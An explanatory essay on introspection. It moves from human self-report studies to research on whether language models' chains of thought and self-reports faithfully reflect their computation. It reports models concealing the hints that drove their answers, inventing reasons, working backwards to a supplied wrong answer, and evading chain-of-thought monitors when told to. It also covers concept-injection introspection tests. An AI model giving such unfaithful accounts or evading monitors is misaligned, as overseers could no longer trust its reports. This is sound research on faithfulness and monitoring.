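Nichols (2000), in *The Mind's "I" and the Theory of Mind's "I"*, replies that the parallel fails in other cases. Children can say what they know before they can say what others know. In another experiment, a woman showed delight at broccoli and disgust at crackers, or the reverse, and then toddlers offered her some food. The 14-month-olds consistently gave her the crackers, which they liked themselves. Nichols takes this to mean that they knew their own desires before they understood hers. But toddlers can hand over a food they like without knowing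 that they like it, so the children's reports about knowledge are better evidence.

Nichols and Stich also press Gopnik on what information the theory uses. If it uses only a person's behaviour and background beliefs, it can't explain how someone sitting still can say what she is thinking about. If instead it uses the person's beliefs and desires themselves, its purpose is unclear, since she could report them without it.

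Nichols and Stich propose a separate monitoring mechanism that copies a belief or desire and labels it. If you believe that the shop is closed, the mechanism takes that belief and, without any reasoning, produces the further belief "I believe that the shop is closed". To explain or predict your behaviour, you still need the theory that you apply to other people. Nichols and Stich therefore expect people to be good at saying what they currently believe or want, and much worse at saying why they did something. Their proposal is consistent with the stocking shoppers, because the mechanism can detect a preference for one pair but not the effect of that pair's position.

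They also expect that one ability can fail without the other. Nichols cites a study by Farrant and colleagues in which autistic children did about as well as other children at describing how they had memorised a list of numbers. One child explained that he had turned a six and an eight into 68. On Gopnik's theory, autistic children should have difficulty reporting their own thoughts, because they often have difficulty with tests of what other people believe.

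In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), the philosopher Peter Carruthers offers an answer to both the joke and the numbers. He argues that people have direct access only to what they can sense, which includes mental images, bodily feelings and silent speech. They have to interpret this evidence, along with their behaviour and circumstances, to work out what they have judged or decided. So someone sitting still can know what she is thinking about by hearing it in her head, and the child may have heard himself repeating "sixty-eight".

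Carruthers expects people to be wrong about their judgments and decisions when the evidence misleads them, just as an observer with the same evidence would be. Choice blindness fits this prediction well. Holding a photograph is strong evidence that you picked it, and Petitmengin and colleagues got much better results when the photograph was face down. To refute Carruthers, someone would have to find a person who correctly reports a decision with no image, inner words, feeling or behaviour to go on. Such a case would favour the monitoring mechanism, but it is hard to rule out the presence of such evidence.

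The philosopher Robert Gordon thinks that people often don't need to look inward. If someone asks whether you believe it will rain, you look at the sky and, if you decide it will, say "I believe it will rain." Gordon calls this an ascent routine. It is a very reliable way to report a present belief, because you form or confirm the belief as you answer. But it gives the wrong answer about a belief you have since given up. The child with the sweet box may have made this mistake by thinking about what was in the box and answering "pencils". Nichols and Stich object that ascent routines can't explain all self-knowledge. For example, you can't find out what you are imagining by looking at the world.

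None of the four theories gives people a direct view of the causes of their choices. Even Nichols and Stich, who allow the most access, say that explaining oneself takes the same kind of reasoning as explaining others. If they are right, Morris and colleagues' participants beat the observers without watching themselves decide. They may have done better because they knew what they wanted, which the observers could only infer from the participants' choices.

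### What makes a faithful report more likely

People are most accurate when they report the contents of their thoughts, such as a sum they have just worked out or an image that came to mind. Nisbett and Wilson accepted this, and thought that people feel they can observe their mental processes partly because they can report intermediate results. An acquaintance of theirs claimed to know how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. This was probably true, and an observer could not have known it, but it didn't explain how he had remembered his uncle's surname. Whether his account was faithful therefore depends on how much detail is required.

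Even people's reports of what they thought become unreliable once they have changed their minds. Goethals and Reckman recorded high-school students' opinions on busing pupils to integrate schools. One to two weeks later, a student working with the experimenters argued them out of their positions in a discussion. The experimenters then asked the students what they had originally thought, and warned that they would check the answers. On average, the students who had originally favoured busing remembered opposing it. A control group remembered its opinions accurately, so the delay alone can't explain the mistake.

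Reporting promptly avoids this problem, but it doesn't reveal a cause that the person never noticed. The shoppers, for example, explained their choice of stockings as soon as they had made it. Nisbett and Wilson expected accurate reports when the real cause is easy to notice and seems plausible, and there is no other plausible cause. They expected people to overlook the order in which options appeared, another person's tone of voice, or something that didn't happen, such as an expected greeting.

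The accuracy of people's accounts also depends on how the question is worded. A person can nearly always give a justification when asked "Why did you choose it?", whereas she may actually remember the answer to "What did you look at first?" Suggesting a possible cause can help if she has overlooked it, but it can also lead her to accept a false one. When Nisbett and Wilson asked viewers of a film whether noise from a power saw had affected their ratings, 55 per cent said that it had lowered at least one, although it had made no detectable difference. Answers about causes therefore need an independent check, such as changing the suspected cause and seeing whether the choice changes.

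Training in explicit rules can make people's reports of what caused their judgments more accurate. Studies of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers compared how much weight they said they gave each piece of information with how much it actually affected their judgments. The studies found serious discrepancies, but nearly all found some agreement. Nisbett and Wilson attribute the agreement to professional training, which teaches people how much weight to give each sign. A clinician who follows the rule she learned can give a faithful account of her diagnosis by reciting that rule. But she could still recite it after she had stopped following it, like the corridor robot after the technician changed its penalty.

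## Does a language model's written reasoning record how it reached its answer?

A person multiplying 36 by 24 on paper uses what she has already written to work out what to write next. A language model does something similar with its chain of thought. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the network processes all the text so far, including the user's question and the model's own reasoning, and calculates how likely each possible token is to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. By the time the model gives its answer, its input includes the whole chain of thought.

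If a language model writes "36 times 4 is 144", it can use the 144 several lines later without working it out again. But the model performs billions of calculations for every word it writes, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), and only the word appears in the text. It can go through several steps of reasoning without writing any of them down.

The question also stays in the input, so something in it can affect the answer without passing through the reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls this a shortcut from the prompt to the answer. By its standard, a chain of thought is faithful only if it is enough to support the answer, includes everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and helps cause the answer. A chain of thought can meet one of these conditions and fail the others, and most tests check only one.

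Many researchers read chains of thought as explanations. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used them also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, the figure was 16 of 42.

### Planting a hint

Nisbett and Wilson could tell that their shoppers had left something out because they had arranged the stockings themselves. Researchers can similarly control what might influence a language model by adding a hint to its prompt. They ask a multiple-choice question, note the model's answer, and ask again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", where B is an option the model didn't choose. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

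Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023. According to the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they used sets of similar cases that differed in some biasing feature, which affected the answer even though none of the chains of thought mentioned it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that when the bias favoured a wrong answer, the models wrote detailed arguments for it and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent.

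In 2025 Chen and colleagues repeated the test on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They used six kinds of hint. In one, the user mentioned a guess. In another, a black square marked the right option in ten worked examples and then marked the hinted option in the real question. Two others were an answer key in the question's metadata and code that appeared to come from the grader. The models often followed the hints without mentioning them.

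Reasoning models usually write a long "thinking" text and then a shorter answer for the user, and a hint may appear in one but not the other. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which 12 models with publicly available parameters had followed a misleading hint:

| Where the text acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
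| Both thinking text and answer | 32.3% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |

So a user who saw only the answer would usually have seen no sign of what caused it. *Lie to Me* (2026) found an extreme case in the model GPT-OSS-120B, which acknowledged the hint in 93 per cent of its thinking texts and in none of its answers.

Both sets of figures come from searching for keywords such as "professor", which is a rough measure. The search would count a text as acknowledging the hint if it mentioned the professor only to dismiss his opinion, even if that opinion had determined the model's answer. It would miss a text that described the hint without using any of the keywords.

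*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* reports the results of running the hint test on 30 models, including some from 2026. Every model followed some hints. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, switched to a wrong option that had a black square beside it on 24 per cent of the questions where it could have. The paper disputes the view that the test has little left to measure, since Anthropic had stated in the system cards it publishes with its models that recent models rarely used such hints. A human designed the experiments, and an automated research system built at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried them out.

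All 30 models were more likely to acknowledge following a hint when it was wrong than when it was right. The median difference was 34 percentage points, but part of this comes from how the test works. A correct hint only counts on questions that the model got wrong the first time, and the model may get such a question right on a second try without using the hint. The test still counts this as a failure to acknowledge the hint. Removing every question that a model had ever got right without a hint, about 41 per cent of the questions, reduced the median difference to 19 points.

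The newest GPT-5.6 models often followed wrong hints and rarely mentioned them, but their developer releases only summaries of their chains of thought, so the models may have mentioned hints that the summaries left out. The measured rate of acknowledgement also depends heavily on which model judges the text. On the same chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1, an older Claude model found far fewer acknowledgements than a newer one. The older judge's result was close to the one Chen and colleagues had published. Nobody had established which judge was right, so a change in the rate from one year to the next could result from using a different judge.

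### Contradictions without a hint

Hints are artificial, and a model might describe its reasoning more accurately when nobody is trying to mislead it. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning in answers to ordinary questions. They asked each question in two versions with the compared items swapped, such as "Is the Ajay River south of Salar de Arizaro?" and "Is Salar de Arizaro south of the Ajay River?" The river is in India and Salar de Arizaro is a salt flat in Argentina, so the correct answers are no and yes.

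Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question 198 times out of 200, typically explaining that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. It also answered no to the second question 126 times out of 200. There it might argue that two places on different continents are too far apart for one to be south of the other in any meaningful sense. Either argument sounds reasonable alone, but if the model had really chosen its answers by hemisphere, it would have used that rule for both questions.

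The researchers put 4,834 such pairs to 15 models, most of them leading models of the time, and collected ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its mistakes fitted a general bias towards yes or no on questions of that type. The rate was 13.49 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had two unfaithful pairs, or 0.04 per cent, when it wrote a short chain of thought before answering. It did slightly worse when allowed much more thinking, because it made up reasons to answer some questions on which it had previously said it lacked information.

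These models may have leaned towards an answer and then found an argument for it. A common pattern was for a model to give a film one release date when answering the first question and a different date when answering the second, which made the same answer seem right both times. But Arcuschin and colleagues point out that the change of wording might instead have led the model to recall a different date, which then determined its answer. The chain of thought would then accurately record how the model reached its answer, even if the date was wrong. They think this is less likely, partly because probes could partly predict the leaning from the network's activations before the reasoning began, although probe results are only correlations.

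The test detects unfaithful reasoning only when a model contradicts itself, and a model could answer every pair consistently while giving a false account of how it reached its answers. The 0.04 per cent rate therefore covers only one kind of failure and does not estimate how often that model's reasoning is unfaithful overall.

### Changing the reasoning itself

In the last section, a person's slip of 134 for 144 carried through to her answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) deliberately put such slips into a language model's reasoning. In one problem, 30 per cent of a fictional people owned a television, and 24 per cent of those owned at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two and chose 7.2 per cent. The researchers then changed the 24 to 20 in its reasoning and let it continue from there. It worked out that 20 per cent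 of 30 per cent is 6 per cent, found that this wasn't an option, and chose 4.67 per cent.

They also cut the reasoning short after each sentence and made the model answer at once. If its answer is already fixed after one sentence of five, the other four didn't change it. The scores below give roughly the average chance that each kind of change altered the answer:

| Task | Cutting the text short | Adding a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
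|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Without the written reasoning, the model would have given nearly all the same answers to the science questions. Its answers to the algebra questions depended heavily on the reasoning. Oddly, on the logic questions, the reasoning often changed the answers but hardly improved them.

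Lanham and colleagues ran two further tests. To check whether a chain of thought helps only by giving the network more tokens, and so more calculations, before it answers, they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. Accuracy didn't rise above what it was with no reasoning at all. To check whether the exact wording carries information that a human reader can't see, they had another model paraphrase the reasoning, and performance stayed about the same. These results are for a single 2023 model, whose chains of thought averaged four sentences.

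Lanham and colleagues also found that on most of their tasks, larger models relied less on their written reasoning. They suggest that a model uses the text more when it can't do the task without it.

Tests like these show whether the text affects the answer, but not whether it describes the process correctly. A model could work out a sum internally and then write down the steps it had used. Cutting the text would not change the answer, but the text would still be accurate. Editing the text also puts the model in an unusual situation, and it may ignore a planted mistake because it spotted it.

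Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoid editing the text. They stop a model just before a step in its reasoning and have it continue afresh 50 times, then do the same from just after the step. The importance of the step, which they call its advantage, is

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*),

where *s* is the text so far and *a* is the step. *V* is the share of continuations from before the step that reach the model's original answer, and *Q* is the share from after it. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and this had no effect on its chances. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, which was right, and the share went from about 52 to about 94 per cent. That gives the step an advantage of 0.42.

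The two remarks look equally important on the page. When Du and colleagues asked other language models to pick out the steps that mattered, the better ones beat a simple baseline but fell well short of what was possible. A model trained for the task did fairly well on responses that ended in a wrong answer and poorly on the rest. A reader who picks out one step in a chain of thought as the turning point may well be wrong, even if every word of the chain played some part.

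Du and colleagues found that the better performance of larger models, and of models in "thinking" mode, came mainly from problems on which the model was already likely to succeed at the first step. In thinking mode the share of such responses rose from 24 to 61 per cent. Their measure doesn't quite support their description of these problems as effectively solved before the response begins, because each of the 50 continuations includes freshly written reasoning. Someone who is good at long division will almost always get the right answer, so no single line of her working will raise her chances much, but she still needs to write the working out.

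Making the model answer immediately is a better way to find out whether it has already settled on an answer. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) does this at many points in the reasoning, trains probes to read the eventual answer from the activations, and compares both methods with a monitor that sees only the text. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the probes and forced answers often gave the final answer near the beginning of the reasoning, long before the text indicated it. The paper calls this reasoning "performative". On harder questions, all three methods improved at a similar pace, as we would expect if the model was working out the answer as it wrote.

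### Comparing the account with the circuit

The tests so far look only at the network's inputs and outputs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, traces some of the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. The network's individual units are hard to interpret because each does several unrelated jobs. The researchers therefore trained a replacement for part of the network, using 30 million "features" that tend to stand for one recognisable thing each, such as Texas or state capitals. For a given input, they could then diagram which features influenced each other and the output.

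A diagram like this is a hypothesis about the original network, so the researchers tested it by intervening on that network. When the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the diagram showed features for Texas as an intermediate step. The researchers suppressed these features and switched on the ones for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This intervention is much like the swaps described earlier for causal abstraction.

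They used the same method to find out how the model adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the approximate size of the sum, while another works out its last digit exactly. The model then combines the two, so an estimate somewhere in the nineties and a last digit of 5 give 95. But when someone asks the model how it got 95, it describes the procedure most people learn at school, which is to add the 6 and the 9, write down 5, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

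Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do addition without any description of how. In that case, its explanation doesn't depend on its method. It resembles the answer a person gives when she infers a plausible reason for her choice.

The model gave this explanation after it had answered, so the explanation played no part in computing the answer. If the model had written "6 plus 9 is 15, carry the 1" before answering, the same words might have been a faithful account, because the model could have used the 15 and the carried 1 to get the answer. The words would still not have described how the network added 6 and 9.

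Anthropic also studied reasoning written before the answer. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that it was computing the root, and the researchers found features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one. When a user supplied a wrong answer to a hard problem, the model sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to that answer.

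This is the most direct evidence available that written reasoning can be false and that it can be true, but it doesn't show how common either is. The diagrams gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the inputs they tried, and they published the successes. Even in those cases, the diagrams captured only a small part of the computation. The model could have calculated the cosine in a way the method can't detect, though the same tools found the square-root step, which makes that less likely.

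### Leaving a cause out and making one up

Suppose the corridor robot takes the 22-metre corridor because the 20-metre one is wet. If it writes that it measured both corridors and took the 22-metre one, it has left out the wet floor. If it writes that the 22-metre corridor was shorter, it has made up a reason. Readers might fill in an omission by asking further questions, but an invented reason leads them to believe something false.

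Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test doesn't distinguish an incomplete account from an unfaithful one. Any short account of a network's computation leaves things out, and the hint may be one of them. They ran the test on three small models with three kinds of hint. In every setting, at least 80 per cent of the chains of thought that accompanied a switched answer didn't mention the hint.

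They then replaced the whole of each text with three dots, which changed the answer in over 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in up to 60 per cent in one. They also trained the model to unlearn single steps of its reasoning. For the smallest Llama model, at least half of the texts they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned. So a model can fail to mention a hint and still use the reasoning it writes.

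They also estimated how much of the hint's effect on the answer passed through the written reasoning. Some of it did even when the text never mentioned the hint, which means the hint changed the reasoning in a way that then changed the answer. This is good evidence against the view that the model has already chosen its answer and such reasoning has no effect on it.

Another of their results is weaker than it looks. They had the models answer each question many times and measured how often at least one chain of thought mentioned the hint. For one model and the professor hint, the figure was close to 90 per cent with 16 attempts, which they take as a sign that the model was leaving the hint out for brevity. But a model that mentions a hint in just 13 per cent of its chains of thought has about an 89 per cent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. A user normally sees only one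 chain of thought, and mentions in the other 15 don't make it more complete. For the black squares and the metadata, extra attempts hardly raised the figure.

Whether an omission makes a chain of thought unfaithful depends on what the reader wants to know. Suppose a professor's opinion leads a model to look for arguments for B, and it finds some and chooses B because of them. The text can then correctly show which steps led to B without showing whether the model would have chosen B without the professor's opinion, and a doctor or a judge would probably care more about the latter. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that a hint might act as a subtle bias that builds up through the text, or might produce an argument so bad that an unhinted model would reject it at once. It proposes distinguishing these cases by restarting the model at different points, as Du and colleagues do. If the bias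 is subtle, every sentence could be true and relevant, and the hint could affect only which sentences the model chose to write.

Some cases, such as the cosine calculation, are clearly inventions, but others are harder to classify. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes models that make a mistake in one step and still reach the right answer, with no correction in the text. This often happens in multi-step maths problems when the model already remembers the answer. The person with 134 in her working couldn't have got 864 from it, so if she had answered 864, we would know the answer came from somewhere else. A reader can sometimes catch an unfaithful account by checking the model's steps, without access to the network.

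### When the model has to write things down

The best reason to trust written reasoning is that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without it. If a problem needs more steps than the network can carry out before producing a token, the model must write intermediate results into the text, just as most people need paper to multiply two four-digit numbers. According to Du and colleagues, Emmons and others concluded in a 2025 paper that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

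METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested this idea in August 2025 by giving models clues to questions they couldn't otherwise answer. Some of the clues were difficult to use. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) states that when a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to tell that the model had used one.

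This explains much of the conflict between the earlier results. A model told that "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" can copy the B straight from the question to its answer without mentioning the hint in its reasoning. It can also lean towards answering no, or add two small numbers, without writing anything about it. In Lanham and colleagues' study, the science questions were easy enough to answer without written reasoning, but the algebra problems weren't. Du and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models. On hard competition problems, the models' reasoning almost always included at least one step that mattered, but on easier problems it often included none.

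If a model is carrying out a complicated plan, the plan would probably have to appear in its written reasoning, where a reader could find it. The reasoning is less useful for checking whether an applicant's name affected a loan decision, because a preference of that kind is simple enough to influence the model without being written down. Even a long, careful chain of thought about the applicant's income wouldn't rule it out.

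The argument also applies only to problems that are too hard for a particular model to solve without writing out intermediate steps. Its successor may be able to solve the same problems without writing them out. Even when the text must contain the intermediate results, they need not be in a form that a person would understand, and the text need not include everything that influenced them.

### What developers report in 2026

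AI companies have a practical interest in this question because they use automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. They use the term "monitorability" for how much such a monitor can learn from the text. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, a 2025 paper whose co-authors included several OpenAI researchers described this kind of monitoring as valuable but "fragile".

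When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model's written reasoning is less informative to monitors than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (*Safety overview*, 2026). The more detailed system card, as quoted by Gizmodo, describes the decrease as "substantial". The findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection, so they don't show that its reasoning is misleading in ordinary use. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, and says it found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text. It still describes preserving monitorability as a core research goal, and concludes that developers need ways to check a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

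One such approach compares the text with the network's activity while the model writes it. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) translates the activations at each layer into representative words and tracks how these words change as the reasoning proceeds. Its central hypothesis is that faithful and unfaithful reasoning follow different paths through the layers, even when the visible text looks much the same. This method requires access to the model's activations, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

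## Can a language model report its internal states directly?

A user can also ask a model directly what is going on inside it, instead of reading its chain of thought. The model will almost certainly give a fluent answer, since it learned from text full of people describing their thoughts. To check that answer, a researcher has to know the model's actual internal state, and the surest way to know it is to set it. Nisbett and Wilson could only change how the stockings were arranged, but a researcher with access to a model's activations can change something closer to the shopper's thoughts.

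### Injecting a concept

Lindsey calls his version of this method concept injection. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. To find the pattern for "dust", Lindsey gives the model the prompt "Tell me about dust" and records its activations at one layer just before it replies. He then subtracts the average activations for many other words, which leaves roughly what is specific to dust. If he adds this pattern to the activations while the model is doing something else, the model becomes more likely to bring up dust. Multiplying the pattern by a larger number strengthens the effect.

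In the main experiment, Lindsey tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it and asks what it detects. The prompt is the same whether or not Lindsey injects anything. To succeed, the model has to say that it notices an injected thought before it mentions the concept, name the concept correctly and write coherently. The order matters because Lindsey's internality criterion rules out reports that depend on the model reading its own output. In one trial, the model denied noticing anything, wrote "amphitheaters" where it made no sense, and then changed its answer. It could have done that just by rereading its own words.

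Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials with 50 randomly chosen words, using the best combination of layer and injection strength that Lindsey found. The best layer was about two thirds of the way through the network. The model never claimed to detect an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection, so luck can't explain the result. It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Weak injections usually went unnoticed, and strong ones took over the reply. Injected with "vegetables", for example, the model said that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Sometimes the injected word affected the reply even though the model denied detecting anything. Injected with "ocean", it made such a denial and then remarked that the ocean was calm.

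An injection might simply make a model more likely to say yes. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same patterns while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no, and it didn't say yes more often. But the wording of the main question made a large difference. When he asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 said yes on 20 per cent of trials without an injection and 42 per cent with one, but only 2 of the 50 replies after an injection hinted at the injected concept.

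Training also affects how well models do. Models trained only to continue text, not to act as assistants, often claimed to detect thoughts when there were none, and did no better overall than expected from their rate of false alarms. Some versions of Claude trained to avoid refusing requests also raised many false alarms. Lindsey ran these tests before Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released in 2025, so current models may do better or worse.

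Even a successful reply can include made-up details. A model may correctly report an injected thought about shouting and add that it feels "overly intense", but the experiment can confirm only that a thought was injected and what it was about.

Lindsey also tested whether an injection makes the model misread its input. For example, he injected the pattern for "bread" while the model read an unrelated sentence. He then asked the model either to name the word it was thinking about or to copy out the sentence. All the Claude models he tested did both far more often than chance would predict, so the injected word didn't just replace the text they were reading.

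Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the photograph experiment on choice blindness. He showed a model a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and typed an unrelated answer such as "bread" into the model's side of the conversation. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. But if he also injected the pattern for "bread" into its activations for the original sentence, the model more often claimed to have meant it and made up a reason for thinking of bread. Injecting the pattern only after the typed answer had no such effect. The model therefore seems to check its earlier activations, as well as whether the word suits the sentence. Most people in the photograph experiment missed the swap, but the model usually caught it unless Lindsey had altered those earlier activations.

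### A prompt that mimics an injection

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) objects that on every trial of Lindsey's main experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are either both true or both false, so a correct answer can't show which of them the model has detected. Suppose the corridor robot has a warning light that comes on for anything unusual, such as a low battery, a stuck wheel or someone editing its memory. If memory editing is the only unusual event in an experiment, the light will look like a tampering detector.

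They therefore added a "gaslight" condition. The prompt opens with several sentences telling the model that it is obsessed with, say, sushi and must mention it in every response. They don't alter the activations. If the model can detect injections specifically, it shouldn't report one here.

Outsiders can't access Lindsey's Claude models, so Singh and colleagues used models with public parameters. Several gave results like Claude's when the only choices were an injected thought or nothing, but they also reported injected thoughts in the gaslight condition. Gemma 3 27B reported an injection on none of the untouched trials, 10.9 per cent of the trials with an injection, and 48.5 per cent of the gaslight trials.

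That test is a little unfair, because a model that notices the strange prompt has no way to say so, and "injected thought" is the closest answer on offer. In a second version, the model could also answer that the researchers had manipulated the prompt. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B with one of the two wordings:

| What the researchers did | Model said nothing happened | Model said "injected thought" | Model said "manipulated prompt" |
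|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

After an injection, the model attributed the manipulation to the prompt almost as often as to the injection. It also called more than half of the manipulated prompts normal, although the manipulation was visible in the text. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models' answers are consistent with, at most, a general sensitivity to irregularity. With the other wording, Llama tended to answer "injected thought" and Qwen 3 32B tended to answer "nothing happened", and neither could reliably distinguish the two kinds of manipulation.

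However, the table doesn't fully fit a general alarm, which should have gone off for the manipulated prompts too. Llama usually missed them, and it said "injected thought" more than twice as often after an injection as after a manipulated prompt. This is weak evidence that its answers depend on injections in particular, because the rates varied a lot between concepts and the researchers reported the settings at which each model did best.

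The depth of the injection may also have affected the result. Llama did best with injections at layer 2 of 80, whereas Claude did best with injections about two thirds of the way through the network. At layer 2, the activations still largely reflect the input words, so a model may be more likely to confuse a change there with a change to its prompt.

Singh and colleagues don't claim that the models lack introspection, and they expect that training could teach a model to tell the two manipulations apart. But they wouldn't accept that ability as proof of what they call second-order computation, in which a model forms a representation about one of its own representations. A few lines of code could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded some size, which would detect injections reliably without forming any representation of them. Smith drew a similar distinction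 with 3-Lisp, where an ordinary program uses the values in its memory and a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of them.

They admit they have no direct test for this, because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another. Better evidence, in their view, would be an internal signal of abnormal processing that responds to many kinds of abnormality and that the model also uses for other purposes, such as expressing doubt about its answer. This is a demanding standard, and the people whose work they criticise hadn't claimed to meet it.

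### The parts that detect and locate an injection

Looking inside the network can show more about how a model produces a report than counting correct answers. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models a prompt listing ten words, each with a label such as a digit from 0 to 9. They injected a concept at one of the words or at none, and the model had to answer with the label of the affected word or "none". Only the first token of the answer counted, so the model couldn't reread what it had written. According to Zou and colleagues, Hahami and others found that in yes-or-no tests, an injection partly shifts models towards saying yes. Asking for a position helps with this problem, because a shift towards yes wouldn't help a model pick the right word out of ten.

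The models named the right word on 44 to 66 per cent of trials with an injection, averaged over six kinds of labels. Guessing among the ten words would be right 10 per cent of the time. Without an injection, Qwen and Gemma correctly answered "none" on almost 90 per cent of trials, and Llama on 63 per cent. Llama's result depended heavily on the labels. When they were digits in shuffled order, it wrongly reported an injection on 87 per cent of trials without one.

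The researchers then looked for the attention heads responsible. An attention head is a part of the network that brings information from some words in the text to another. Much as in the interchange interventions described earlier, they took the outputs of selected heads from a run with an injection and put them into a run without one, or the reverse. They found two groups:

- A set of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers, about 3 to 4 per cent of all the heads in each model, affects whether the model reports an injection. Giving these heads the outputs from an injected run makes the model report a position when nothing has happened, and restoring their normal outputs makes it answer "none" more often after an injection.
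- One or two "router heads" in a later layer affect which word it names. When the researchers redirected these heads' attention to a different word, the models tended to name that word instead.

To see how the groups interact, Zou and colleagues combined the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one word with the router heads' outputs from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' word on about 38 to 40 per cent of trials and the gate heads' word on 3 to 5 per cent. When the gate heads had their normal outputs, the models often answered "none" even if the router heads carried the position of an injection. A model can therefore contain the information needed to answer correctly and still give the wrong answer. Macar, Lindsey and others had earlier described a similar arrangement, in which internal features that signal a change suppress others that produce the default "no".

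The models located some concepts better than others. For the easier concepts, the main change that the gate heads could respond to was 8 to 22 per cent larger, but the heads' queries, which determine what they look for in the text, picked up that change 20 to 80 per cent more strongly. The strength of the signal therefore wasn't the main reason for the difference.

Zou and colleagues also tested random patterns of the same size as the concept patterns. A general anomaly detector should notice these too, but the models reported a position about as often as they did with no pattern, and named the correct position on at most 6.7 per cent of trials. The researchers take this as evidence against such a detector.

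However, the comparison is biased toward their conclusion, because they searched each model's vocabulary for the 300 concepts that worked best but didn't select the random patterns this way. The result shows that the models don't react to every disturbance of a given size, but not that they react to concepts in general. Lindsey got Opus 4.1 to detect random patterns on 9 of 100 trials, using a larger push than he used for concepts.

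The injections in Llama and Gemma were also at the first layer, even closer to the input than in Singh and colleagues' experiment. To check whether the models were merely noticing an out-of-place word, Zou and colleagues typed the concept's name into the list instead. The models then identified its position on only 1 to 11 per cent of trials, so an early injection isn't equivalent to a change of wording.

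### A test that found nothing

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, reached a much more negative result with eight models from seven developers. He gave each model questions from ordinary benchmarks, altered one part of its computation, and asked whether anything had changed. He matched each altered run with a sham run that used the same questions and no alteration. A model that always says something changed would be right on every altered run but wrong on every sham run.

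Ferrara's main measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It compares the strength of the model's report *g* on a randomly chosen altered run with its strength on a randomly chosen sham run:

AUROC = P(*g*(altered) > *g*(sham)) + ½ P(*g*(altered) = *g*(sham)).

A score of 1 means every altered run gets a stronger report than every sham run. A model that always gives the same answer produces only ties, so it scores 0.5.

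Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the models scored 0.5007. With so many runs, Ferrara could put any advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points. The conclusion held in a separate set of 19,520 measurements, in which he varied the component he altered, the layer, the subject of the questions and the timing of the report.

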